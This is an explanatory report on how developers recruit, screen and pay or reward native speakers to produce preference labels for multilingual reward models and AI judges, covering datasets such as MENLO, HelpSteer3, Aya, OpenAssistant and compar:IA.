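# Collecting preference labels from native speakers to train multilingual reward models and AI judges

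## Why native speakers are asked to label preferences

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Developers correct this in a later stage, much of which relies on people comparing answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. That mark is a preference label. The usual method for improving a model with many such labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

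Most preference labels in open datasets are for English text, but people use language models in many other languages. Someone who doesn't read Czech can't tell whether a Czech answer sounds natural. Some developers therefore recruit native speakers, people who grew up using the language, as paid workers or volunteers to compare answers.

### From a Czech prompt to a trained model

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, on them. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy model, so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

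In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a dataset to grade how native-like a model's answers are. One prompt asks, in Czech, for a catchy pitch to investors about a revolutionary local hotel business, short enough to deliver in under three minutes. Annotators graded two language-model answers to it. Answer A invites the investors to picture themselves travelling around the country in search of more than a bed and a roof. Answer B announces a revolutionary project in the hotel sector, then lists its features in bullets and gives a numbered list of reasons to invest. Annotators gave A 4 out of 5 and B 3, so A is the preferred answer.

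The pair then joins a dataset as a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Some datasets also include how strong the preference was. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records like the answer key to a mathematics problem. People make these judgements under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. The basic record also leaves out the reason for the preference, so the reward model has to learn from many pairs what made A sound better to a Czech speaker.

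A standard reward model is itself a language model with one small layer added, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number, the score. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry rule, which ties scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the first hotel pitch, A, at 1.2 and the second at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning. The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the winning answer. Here A won, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the two scores had been swapped, A's probability would have been 31% and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce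 the average loss, which raises the scores of winners relative to those of losers.

The rule uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both pitches changes nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt. The rule also accounts for disagreement among annotators. If three in four Czech speakers prefer A, the best-fitting difference for that pair is ln 3, about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that a speaker prefers A. If the labels come instead from people who find B more businesslike, the difference changes sign, and the problem can't be detected from the calculation.

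In the last step, the policy model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization and related methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy model on the preference pairs themselves. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want and that policy models tend to over-optimise it. It is therefore important that labellers can recognise unnatural language. If the reward model gives high scores to stiff, translated-sounding Czech, the policy model will produce more of it than the labellers ever saw.

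### Scores and written verdicts

The scalar reward model described so far takes in text and outputs a number without an explanation. An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in words. Whitehouse and colleagues give their judge a prompt, two answers and a five-point grading guide, and instruct it to write out its analysis before grading each answer. The two grades imply a preference. Developers can use such a judge with instructions alone or train it further on human labels.

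An AI judge becomes a generative reward model when developers use a number taken from its written verdict as the reward in training. In the MENLO experiment, the policy model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a trained judge graded them in pairs, and each answer's reward was the average of its grades.

A generative judge takes more than a hundred times as much computing time per score as a scalar reward model, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. This is because the judge may write hundreds of words for each score, while the scalar model does the work of producing one.

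Reward models and AI judges use human labels in different ways. A scalar reward model learns from the labels which answers are better, building on what its underlying language model learned earlier. An untrained judge doesn't learn from preference labels, so native speakers' labels serve only to check its judgments. A trained judge can already evaluate answers before it is trained on the labels, and that training corrects its judgments.

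### What a native speaker notices

The losing Czech pitch twice uses a verb form called the transgressive, in *vytvářejíc* ("creating") and *minimalizujíce* ("minimising"). English business prose is full of such -ing clauses, but modern Czech keeps the form mostly for literary effect and set phrases, so it sounds bookish in a pitch meant to be spoken aloud. The first of the two also has the wrong ending for its masculine subject. A reader working from an English translation would see "creating a unique environment for our guests" and find nothing odd. The winning pitch also has a slip, an adjective with a colloquial ending, but it sounds like someone speaking to a room. Whitehouse and colleagues print the grades without the annotators' reasons, so the grammar is only a likely cause of the lower grade, and the bullet points may have hurt just as much.

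Register, the level of formality that suits the occasion, is the hardest of these things for non-native speakers to judge. An answer can use correct words throughout and still have the wrong register. The MENLO grading guide for formality gives the bottom grade to an answer whose tone is far too formal or too casual for its setting, and the top grade only to one whose tone suits the setting and that also follows local conventions for a letter or an application form.

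Anyone can look up a fact, but a grader who doesn't know the area may not think to. A Hebrew prompt in the same dataset is a question about how to get from Ben Gurion airport to the Tel Aviv Hilton by public transport. One answer recommends the train to Savidor Center station and says the station is close to the hotel. The station is inland beside the motorway, and the hotel is on the beach. A grader in another country would have little reason to doubt the answer and might reward it for mentioning the train, which the other answer leaves out. The annotators gave the train answer a 2 and the other a 3, again without printed reasons.

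An answer in the wrong language is the easiest fault to catch, and software can often detect it. But English-only preference data contains no pairs in which an answer lost because of its language, so a reward model fitted to that data is not directly trained to penalise this fault. Wang and colleagues explicitly told their multilingual annotators to penalise answers that were not in the expected language.

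AI judges can miss translated-sounding text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 30 languages, ten each with much, middling and little text available for training, using 200 reading-comprehension items per language. For each item, an AI judge chose between a human-written text and a version of it that had been through machine translation and back. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted towards the share favouring the machine version. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed little bias towards the machine version in languages with much training text and far more in languages with little, where native annotators are also hardest to replace.

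The judge tended to favour texts whose internal representation was closer to English and texts that were easier to predict from an English version. These are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues concede that tracing the bias to particular training data is difficult. The test also relies on the assumption that the human text is better. Retraining can reduce the bias. A judge that Zhang and colleagues trained to separate such cues from quality showed, on average, 56% to 80% less bias than one with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. Measuring the improvement still required human-written text for comparison.

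The policy models have the same leaning when they write. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) measured how far the vocabulary and sentence structure of model output depart from natural usage in English, French and Chinese. For its remedy, the researchers created preference pairs by artificially manipulating text instead of asking native speakers to choose between answers. So automatic methods can partly correct unnatural writing, at least in languages with plenty of reference text.

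Developers can also translate English preference pairs and keep the English labels. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) did this with 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, an English dataset, using an OpenAI model to translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Each pair keeps its original winner even if translation changed the quality of either answer. UltraFeedback's own labels came from GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues note, so the Swahili labels don't reflect any person's choice. They may be good enough for judging whether an answer is helpful or complete, but a reward model could learn from them only by accident that one Swahili phrasing is more natural than another.

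### Native, fluent and resident

People use "native speaker" to cover several qualifications, and programs are often vague about which one they required. A native speaker grew up with the language, a fluent speaker may have learned it at thirty and passed a test, and a resident lives where people speak it now. Someone who grew up in Prague but has lived in Toronto for twenty years will notice a misused transgressive (a Czech verb form) but may not know what a tram ticket costs in Prague. A fluent newcomer to Tel Aviv may know the local fares but miss grammatical errors in Hebrew.

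Usage also varies by place within a language, so a native speaker from Lisbon is the wrong judge of whether an answer sounds right in São Paulo. MENLO counts language varieties, each specific to a place or script. It separates Brazilian Portuguese from European Portuguese, and Hindi in Devanagari from Hindi in Latin letters.

Whitehouse and colleagues wanted native speakers from the relevant region, but the company that recruited most of their annotators found people in the right places only "whenever possible" and required everyone to pass a fluency certification. For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues list language fluency as the entry requirement. Yet *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains on that data, describes the annotations as coming from native speakers. Many of the annotators may well be native speakers, but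 a fluency requirement does not establish that.

Annotators also produce different kinds of data. The Czech grades of 4 and 3 are evaluation labels, which each rate a single answer on a fixed scale. A preference label records only which answer won. Two evaluation labels from the same person yield a preference unless they tie, but nobody can recover the grades from a preference, and the winner may still be a bad answer. For a written demonstration, the annotator writes the answer, and developers train the model to imitate it word by word, usually before any preference training. Writing a good hotel pitch takes far more skill and time than recognising one. Comparisons also show a model both what to copy and what to avoid.

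### How little data there was

For years, developers who wanted human preference labels outside English had almost nothing to download. Wang and colleagues compared nine general-purpose preference datasets released between April 2022 and March 2025. They mark only two as multilingual, OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from April 2023, and their own HelpSteer3. The other seven include the best-known datasets, some of which contain no human labels in any language because GPT-4 chose the preferred responses. The comparison covers only a selection of datasets, chosen by researchers presenting their own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), adds Chatbot Arena, a public voting site where votes span 96 languages but the vast majority are in English.

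A dataset described as multilingual can also cover fewer languages, and cover them less evenly, than the word suggests. Of HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons, 8,063 are in the multilingual part, which covers 13 languages. Chinese accounts for 30% of these and Indonesian for 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons. There is no Arabic, no Hindi and no African language. The researchers sampled prompts in proportion to an existing collection of ChatGPT conversations, so languages that were rare in that collection are rare or missing in HelpSteer3.

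Newer collections offer more choice. MENLO has 6,423 annotated pairs in 47 language varieties, or roughly 137 per variety. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described by Ziems and colleagues, drew on 15,000 participants in five countries. But the quantities remain modest. In 2026, *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* combined HelpSteer3 with CARE, another human-labelled dataset, and trained on 4,885 examples in 14 languages, an average of about 350 per language.

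## Recruiting volunteers: Aya, OpenAssistant and public voting sites

Some programs collect labels without paying anyone. Aya and OpenAssistant, two projects from 2023, asked volunteers to write, edit and judge answers for public datasets. Public voting sites, such as Chatbot Arena and the French government's compar:IA, offer free use of chatbots and ask visitors which of two answers they prefer. Organizers can't assign work to unpaid contributors, so the languages and tasks covered depend on who takes part and what they choose to do.

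### How Aya found people

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, ran Aya as a year-long open project to build a dataset of prompts and answers written or corrected by fluent speakers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight months of collection produced 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages.

The 3,000 people in 119 countries usually credited with creating Aya are the 2,997 who registered on the project's website, counted by country of residence. Some of those countries had only one registered user. The dataset's 65 languages had an average of 24.75 annotators each, or about 1,600 in total, counting anyone who worked in two languages twice. So probably not much more than half of the people who registered wrote or edited anything in the final dataset. Some accounts of Aya give 110 countries instead, most likely because they count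 only people who contributed.

The project recruited through personal networks. Six regional leads, themselves volunteers, chose 84 "language ambassadors" for the languages of their regions. Ambassadors had to be natively fluent. They spread the word among other speakers, picked suitable source texts, reported problems with the data and ran online sessions where people wrote together. Ordinary contributors only had to tick the languages they knew on a sign-up form. A weekly meeting introduced newcomers to the project and ended with everyone submitting a few pairs.

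The sign-in method also affected recruitment. At first people could join only through Discord, a chat service that is blocked or little used in some countries. When the organisers added Google sign-in, registrations jumped in several new countries. About 46% of users came through a phone browser, so a site that worked only on desktop computers might have lost many of them.

### Writing, editing and reviewing

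The platform offered three tasks. In an original annotation, a volunteer wrote a prompt and its answer, ideally about the language's culture, history or region. In a re-annotation, a volunteer gave an existing pair a thumbs up or down and edited anything that needed improving. The existing pairs included about a million machine-translated ones supplied by the organisers, as well as those the volunteers had written. In the feedback task, another volunteer saw a pair before and after an edit and rated the edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). If the rating was below 5, the reviewer could correct the pair further.

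A public leaderboard rewarded volume at first, with two points for an original pair and up to three for a re-annotation. Halfway through the project the organisers introduced the Aya Score, which made the reward depend on other volunteers' opinions:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

Here E is the number of pairs the volunteer edited, and Q is the average rating of those edits. C is the number of original pairs the volunteer wrote, and T₊/T is the share of those pairs' ratings that were thumbs up. Someone with 100 edits averaging 4.2 and 50 original pairs with 80% approval scores 1.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 160. If the edits had averaged 3, meaning no noticeable difference, they would have added nothing to the score, which would have been 40.

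After the change, volunteers submitted more and wrote longer answers. They gave each other's original Aya pairs a thumbs up about 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs from xP3, an older multilingual dataset that researchers had built by inserting existing data into templates.

Sindhi had only one active annotator, though, so peer review wasn't possible there. Even in larger groups, Singh and colleagues can't guarantee that someone checked every entry. One contributor made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Arabic without understanding what a prompt was. They used an extract from a text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction to continue it. The average volunteer was active on only five days, which left little time to learn from corrections. Paid programs can at least include hidden test items with trusted answers and drop people who fail them.

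### Demonstrations, with few comparisons

The Aya Dataset is mainly a set of demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with an answer. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of these pairs from scratch and edited existing pairs to produce the other 65,270. They did not choose between two model answers, so a developer can't fit a reward model to this data directly.

The feedback task came closest to a comparison, because a reviewer who rated an edit "much better than the original" was in effect giving a preference label with a strength. The dataset also contains 43,641 edits of prompt-answer pairs that other volunteers had written, and a developer could treat each edited answer as preferred over the earlier one. But these edits made the answers 40% longer on average, and the project had urged volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. A reward model trained on these comparisons could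 easily learn to score longer answers higher and learn little about what makes Yoruba or Tamil sound natural.

Researchers can also keep Aya's prompts and get the preferences from somewhere else. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) built an AI judge for 72 languages, partly from arena votes. To test it, they trained a policy model by direct preference optimization on prompts that included some from the Aya Dataset, using the judge instead of human labellers to choose the better answers. The Aya volunteers therefore supplied some of the prompts but had no direct influence on which answers won. Separately, 20 annotators in 12 languages compared written reasoning from MR3 and other judges, and often preferred MR3's.

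### Who turned up for Aya

Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, has the most entries in the Aya dataset, 14,597. Kurdish has only 79, although it too has tens of millions of speakers. Asian languages account for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%. Languages from Europe, Latin America and elsewhere make up the remaining 13.8%, even though 42 of the 101 languages on the organisers' original list were European.

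This is nearly the reverse of most language data, in which European languages are well represented. Singh and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including what people's time is worth elsewhere, attitudes to sharing data, and a belief that existing technology serves one's language badly, but they didn't test them. The last reason best fits what the ambassadors said. Telugu schools teach a traditional form of poetry called Sathakam, which chatbots have little information about, and the Telugu ambassador told a Toronto newspaper that "we made sure to include as many Sathakams as we could find". The Malagasy ambassador planned events to build voice-to-text apps with the data, for speakers who can't read. Some contributors wrote with their grandparents.

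The organisers added smaller rewards: certificates and Aya clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, and a daily Discord message naming the top ten contributors. These rewards suit people who are already keen. Most volunteers were active just after joining and then gradually stopped contributing, while a small group continued for months.

As a result, a few people wrote most of the data in many languages. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu one person did. A model trained on the Zulu data learns that one person's Zulu, interests and opinions. Bigger languages have the same problem, though it is less visible. Singh and colleagues warn that the French data could include a lot about the history and food of France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

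English had the most annotators, 130, despite a request to concentrate on other languages. English was a second language for 95 of these annotators, although the project was about speakers' own languages.

Some languages lost volunteers because of events outside the organisers' control. Burmese started with 35 motivated people, who withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar. The ambassador for the Armenian language also left because of a conflict. Power cuts ended meetings early. The organisers could not send thank-you gifts to everyone, because they found no carrier for parcels to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

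### OpenAssistant's rankings

OpenAssistant collected preferences from volunteers who wanted an open alternative to ChatGPT. They wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 12 April 2023 over 13,500 people had produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The ratings are evaluation labels on five-point scales for attributes such as quality, politeness and creativity.

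The preference labels come from a separate ranking task, in which a volunteer dragged two or more replies to the same message into order. Under the guidelines, volunteers were to rank first by factual accuracy and helpfulness, and not by length or their own beliefs. An honest "I don't know" belonged below a correct reply and above a wrong one. The published settings required each reply to appear in three rankings.

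Volunteers often disagreed, so Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule. Suppose seven volunteers rank replies A, B and C from best to worst. Three rank them ABC, two rank them BCA, and two rank them CAB. A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. No order can satisfy all three results, because they form a circle. Tideman's method goes through the results from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would close a circle. It accepts A over B and B over C, rejects C over A, and produces the order ABC.

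That order gives a reward model three pairs to learn from. It omits the margins, however, so a preference that all seven people shared looks the same as one that split them four to three. A developer would need each person's ranking to train the reward model on how divided Spanish speakers were.

A larger limitation is that the volunteers ranked replies written by other people. A reward model has to score replies written by a language model, which can have different flaws. When Kilcher and colleagues used their reward models in training, the policy models improved on some benchmarks but not on others. They suspect that the human-written replies were part of the reason and planned to collect rankings of model output.

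OpenAssistant also shows which tasks people will do without pay. So many volunteers wrote opening prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones would continue. At the time of release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were still waiting in that lottery and contained only the opening prompt. Replies earned more points because writing a good one took research, and volunteers received some of those points only if others ranked the reply highly. Some volunteers pasted in text from ChatGPT. Moderators banned those they caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues concede that some of this text probably remains.

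In a survey of 270 volunteers, 62% called the tasks enjoyable, 41% called them repetitive, and over 95% were glad to have taken part. The survey was shared on the project's Discord channel, so people who had got bored and left were unlikely to see it. Kilcher and colleagues reported a share of men of 89% and a median age of 26.

OpenAssistant collected the most messages in languages where it was well publicized. Its dataset description lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, or 45% and 27% of the total. (Singh and colleagues give 42.8% for English, perhaps because they counted only part of the data.) Russian comes third with under 6%. The project grew out of an English-speaking programming community, and it drew many Spanish messages because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted it, above all the YouTuber Carlos Santana in a popular video. Catalan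 has more messages than Italian or Japanese. Indonesian has 115, Bengali has 82, and Hindi, with several hundred million speakers, isn't on the list.

### Voting sites

A visitor to a voting site types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. The visitor gets free use of many models and the small pleasure of finding out which two answered, and the site gets a preference label.

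Public voting sites can collect labels quickly. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) gathered about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). That averages under three votes per address, so the site depends on many occasional voters, whereas Aya depended on a few devoted people. A later release from LMArena (2025) contains 140,000 conversations from just over three months, 17 April to 25 July 2025.

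The 2025 release covers 126 languages, but 52% of it is in English and 10% in Polish. The other 124 languages share the remaining 38%, an average of about 430 conversations each, and many must have far fewer. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* points out, different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt, so each comparison usually has only one person's vote. This means a developer usually can't check arena voters against each other, as OpenAssistant could when three volunteers judged the same replies.

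France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened compar:IA, a voting site for French, in October 2024. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), though one passage in the paper suggests that the vote count includes reactions to single messages. About 89% of the data is in French. Volunteers are unpaid and need no account, but they must tick a box to consent. The site doesn't rank users or award badges.

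Fewer labels are usable for training a French reward model. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, started from the July 2026 release, which has about 208,000 reactions of all kinds. They kept one vote from each French conversation with a clear winner, which left 137,293. That is still 17 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer3 has across 13 languages. But the licence restricts answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones to analysis and evaluation, so developers who want to train on the votes have to leave those conversations out.

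French voters partly reward presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model that also accounted for differences in formatting, length and wording between the two answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance in an otherwise even match from 50% to about 53%. More varied vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, was associated with 17% higher odds, or a chance of about 54%. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking.

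The vocabulary result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that at least some voters read the answers. Visitors can see bold type at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice that its wording is varied. The result doesn't establish that they noticed good French, since a model with a wide vocabulary may be better in other ways. Not all of the formatting effect is bias, either. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks and found no sign that it measured ability better than the raw ranking.

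### Who votes, and on what

Unpaid programs don't control who volunteers, but some know more about their annotators than others. Aya asked for age range, gender, country and dialects at sign-up, so its organisers can report that 68% of users were men and more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. compar:IA doesn't ask for personal details, to make voting easy and protect privacy. Termignon and colleagues think that its public leans towards people with an interest in AI, but they can't correct for this. They also can't tell whether a voter is from Lyon or Montréal, or is a German practising French. A developer can assume only that someone who voted on a French answer could read it well enough to have an opinion.

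In Aya and OpenAssistant, other volunteers could notice when a contributor wrote a language badly. OpenAssistant deleted many messages because they were labeled with the wrong language. Voting sites have no such check, because a vote contains no writing. Someone with poor French can vote for the answer with simpler sentences, and that vote looks like any other.

Voting site operators also have little control over prompts. compar:IA offers suggestions, but visitors use them for less than 6% of queries. Because the site publishes conversations, people tend not to enter work or confidential material, so the data includes little about law, health care and office work. They may also type short test questions that they would never ask in daily life. Many visitors come from schools, and natural science and education make up 32% of the topics. Aya and OpenAssistant could guide what volunteers wrote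 with instructions, examples and points. However, those volunteers wrote what they imagined a user would ask, while some visitors to a voting site actually want the answer.

Voting sites are easier to sustain than volunteer campaigns like Aya, which collected data for eight months and relied on enthusiasm, weekly meetings and parcels of clothing. Each new model gives visitors to a voting site something new to try, and compar:IA also has a ministry's support. It is now part of the AI course on Pix, a national platform for digital skills, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. This should keep votes coming in and further increase the share cast by students.

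It is not yet clear whether this works for smaller languages. compar:IA's entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance register (2025) lists Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania as countries where the team is setting up the service. The team aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes per language. By February 2026 the site had 1,240 prompts in Danish and 357,842 in French. France has about eleven times as many people as Denmark, so population explains only a small part of that gap, but the French site also started more than a year earlier.

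### Should the work be unpaid?

Volunteer projects can make preference data more widely available. LMSYS cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2, and Meta didn't release the data. Most universities and small companies can't spend that much, but they can download OpenAssistant for free. Volunteers may also care more about the work. The Telugu ambassador went looking for poems because they mattered to Telugu speakers, and it isn't clear that an hourly wage would motivate the same effort. Termignon and colleagues add that people who vote without a reward are giving a spontaneous opinion, while paid annotators are completing a task.

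That last argument is weaker for Aya and OpenAssistant because they also rewarded volunteers, with points and leaderboards. Some Aya volunteers may have written longer answers because they thought longer answers were better, and others to raise their scores.

The main objection is that Aya is unfair to its volunteers, because its licence lets any company, including Cohere, build products on text that people in Madagascar or Nigeria wrote for free. One answer is that the volunteers knew the data would be open, and many wanted companies to use it because products work worse in languages missing from the training data. I think this is a good answer for an ambassador with plans for the data, but a weaker one for someone who made 5,000 contributions and received a certificate and some clothes.

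Unpaid work also selects for people with spare time, a stable internet connection and an interest in AI, and they can skip tedious tasks. Cohere seems to have recognised this, since the Aya team hired professional annotators to correct translations of test prompts in six languages, with a second person checking each one. Reading and comparing two long answers several hundred times is similarly tedious. Volunteers have made many such comparisons in English and French, where there are enough casual visitors, but nothing in Aya or OpenAssistant suggests that they would do so in Kurdish.

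## Hiring and screening paid native speakers

An organiser with a budget can choose which languages to cover and turn away unsuitable applicants. Most such organisers hire a vendor, a company that recruits, trains, manages and pays the annotators. The organiser may never speak to the annotators and relies on the vendor's checks to know who they are.

### Five programs

Vendors supplied the annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and most of the annotators for Meta's MENLO. Meta also hired annotators through a labelling platform for a much larger dataset, Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In India, Microsoft worked with Karya, a company that offers digital work with a focus on rural and marginalised communities. Karya's workers compared language models in ten Indian languages for *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma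 and colleagues, 2024). The smallest program used 17 annotators to build IndoPref, an Indonesian dataset. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) doesn't state whether the annotators were paid or how much.

| Program | Organiser and recruiter | Languages | Size | Annotators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | NVIDIA, through Translated | 13 | 8,063 comparisons | Fluent speakers | Wang and colleagues |
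| MENLO | Meta, through an unnamed vendor, plus its own experts | 47 varieties | 6,423 pairs | Somewhere from 530 to 1,934 | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Meta, through an unnamed platform | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PARIKSHA | Microsoft and Karya | 10 Indian languages | 21,690 comparisons and 2,880 rated answers | Native speakers employed by Karya | Watts and colleagues |
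| IndoPref | Researchers in Bandung and the United States | Indonesian | 4,099 pairs | 17 | Wiyono and colleagues |

About 154,000 of the Community Alignment comparisons (66%) are not in English. That is 19 times as many as HelpSteer3 has, but they cover only four languages, while HelpSteer3 covers 13, though unevenly.

PARIKSHA has 2,002 comparisons in Odia alone, but they all come from 20 questions. Native speakers at Microsoft and Karya wrote five questions on health, five on finance and ten on local culture for each language, and every model answered all of them. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so 20 questions produce 1,820 comparisons, and the researchers repeated 10% of these with the answers swapped. This design suits its purpose of ranking 30 models, but the comparisons would cover very few subjects if used to train a reward model.

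IndoPref has a milder version of this limit. Its 4,099 pairs come from 522 prompts, each with answers from five models. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch and adapted others, such as the mathematics and coding tasks, from teaching material. IndoPref still has about 24 times as many Indonesian pairs as HelpSteer3, which has about 170.

### Counting the people

The preference labels in Community Alignment come from 3,603 people hired through the labelling platform in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Ziems and colleagues give the number of participants as 15,000, but that figure comes from a separate survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. To measure how much people's values differ, the researchers asked each adult to pick a favourite from four answers to each of 20 prompts.

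The number of annotators in MENLO is harder to determine. According to the paper's appendix, the vendor provided three annotators for each of 47 languages, and Meta hired one expert for each of 43. That makes 184 people, but the main table lists 1,934. That total adds separate counts for the four qualities that annotators graded (fluency, tone, localised tone and localised factuality), so anyone who graded two of them probably appears twice.

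Double counting can't explain the whole gap. If all 184 people had worked on all four qualities, the table's counts would total 736. The largest count for a single quality is 530, so at least 530 people took part if the table is right. Whitehouse and colleagues also mention screening more than 1,000 annotators. The appendix may mean that three vendor annotators graded each pair, or that the vendor kept three places filled as people came and went. Depending on which count is right, either four people or at least eleven decided what counts as good Nepali in the data.

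HelpSteer3 had over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but that total covers the whole dataset, most of which is not multilingual. It doesn't show how many people judged Korean or Polish.

### How a vendor can affect the labels

NVIDIA used two vendors to staff HelpSteer3. The translation company Translated staffed the multilingual part, and Scale AI staffed the general, science and code parts. Multilingual annotators needed fluency, while science annotators needed a relevant degree and code annotators needed experience as software engineers.

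The two groups used the same rating scale differently. Annotators could call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. Scale AI's annotators most often chose "better" for one answer or the other. The multilingual labels clustered around the middle of the scale, where the two answers are rated nearly equal.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when people may have asked simpler questions in other languages.

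The code prompts weaken the second explanation, because they also came from ShareGPT and their labels show strong preferences. But code either runs or fails, so one answer may be clearly better more often. To separate the two explanations, NVIDIA would have needed both vendors to label some of the same comparisons.

This matters to a developer who trains on how strongly annotators prefer an answer as well as which answer they prefer. If "slightly better" from Translated means about the same as "better" from Scale AI, the reward model will learn that good and bad answers differ less in Korean than in English.

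### MENLO's entrance tests

MENLO gives the most detailed account of screening. Applicants first went through the vendor's identity and location checks, then a fluency certification in the language they would work in.

The applicant then learned the grading rules from a walkthrough video, written clarifications and practice quizzes. In the qualification quiz that followed, the applicant graded sample answers and answered true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the rules.

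In the last step, applicants took a practice test for each of the four qualities. They had to reach 80% accuracy against grades that Whitehouse and colleagues had assigned themselves. Applicants who scored lower received more training and were not automatically rejected.

Experts took the same practice tests as vendor annotators but went through different steps first. After a first selection, each expert had a 30-minute interview about the language with a subject specialist. They then attended live training sessions, where the researchers explained the guidelines. During the project, experts could join two or three question sessions a week, while vendor annotators had one.

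The practice tests used English examples, so someone applying to grade Nepali had to grade the fluency and tone of English. A high score showed that they understood the rules and applied them as the researchers did, but not that they could tell stiff Nepali from natural Nepali. Only the fluency certification tested vendor annotators in their own language before they started. Such certificates usually establish that a person can use a language well, which requires less skill than noticing that a sentence sounds translated.

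The researchers wrote the test in English partly because they could not write trusted answers in 47 language varieties. They had tried an early version of the task in Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian, which they speak, and struggled to agree with each other even in those languages. A single English test was also cheaper to write and made the scores comparable.

A program could test applicants in their own language even if no one on its core team can read it. Applicants would choose between a local writer's paragraph and the same paragraph after machine translation into English and back, a test researchers have used on AI judges. An applicant who often preferred the back-translated version would be a poor choice for grading fluency. The test wouldn't show whether applicants have local knowledge, such as bus fares.

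### A trial period instead of an exam

Community Alignment asked annotators for their own opinions and told them to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. The researchers couldn't mark most answers right or wrong, so their screening checked whether people were paying attention and could explain their choices.

Every new annotator completed ten multi-turn trial tasks with the same structure as the real ones. About 9% of the trial tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. For example, the answers to a request for a school science project essay might be an essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The program removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

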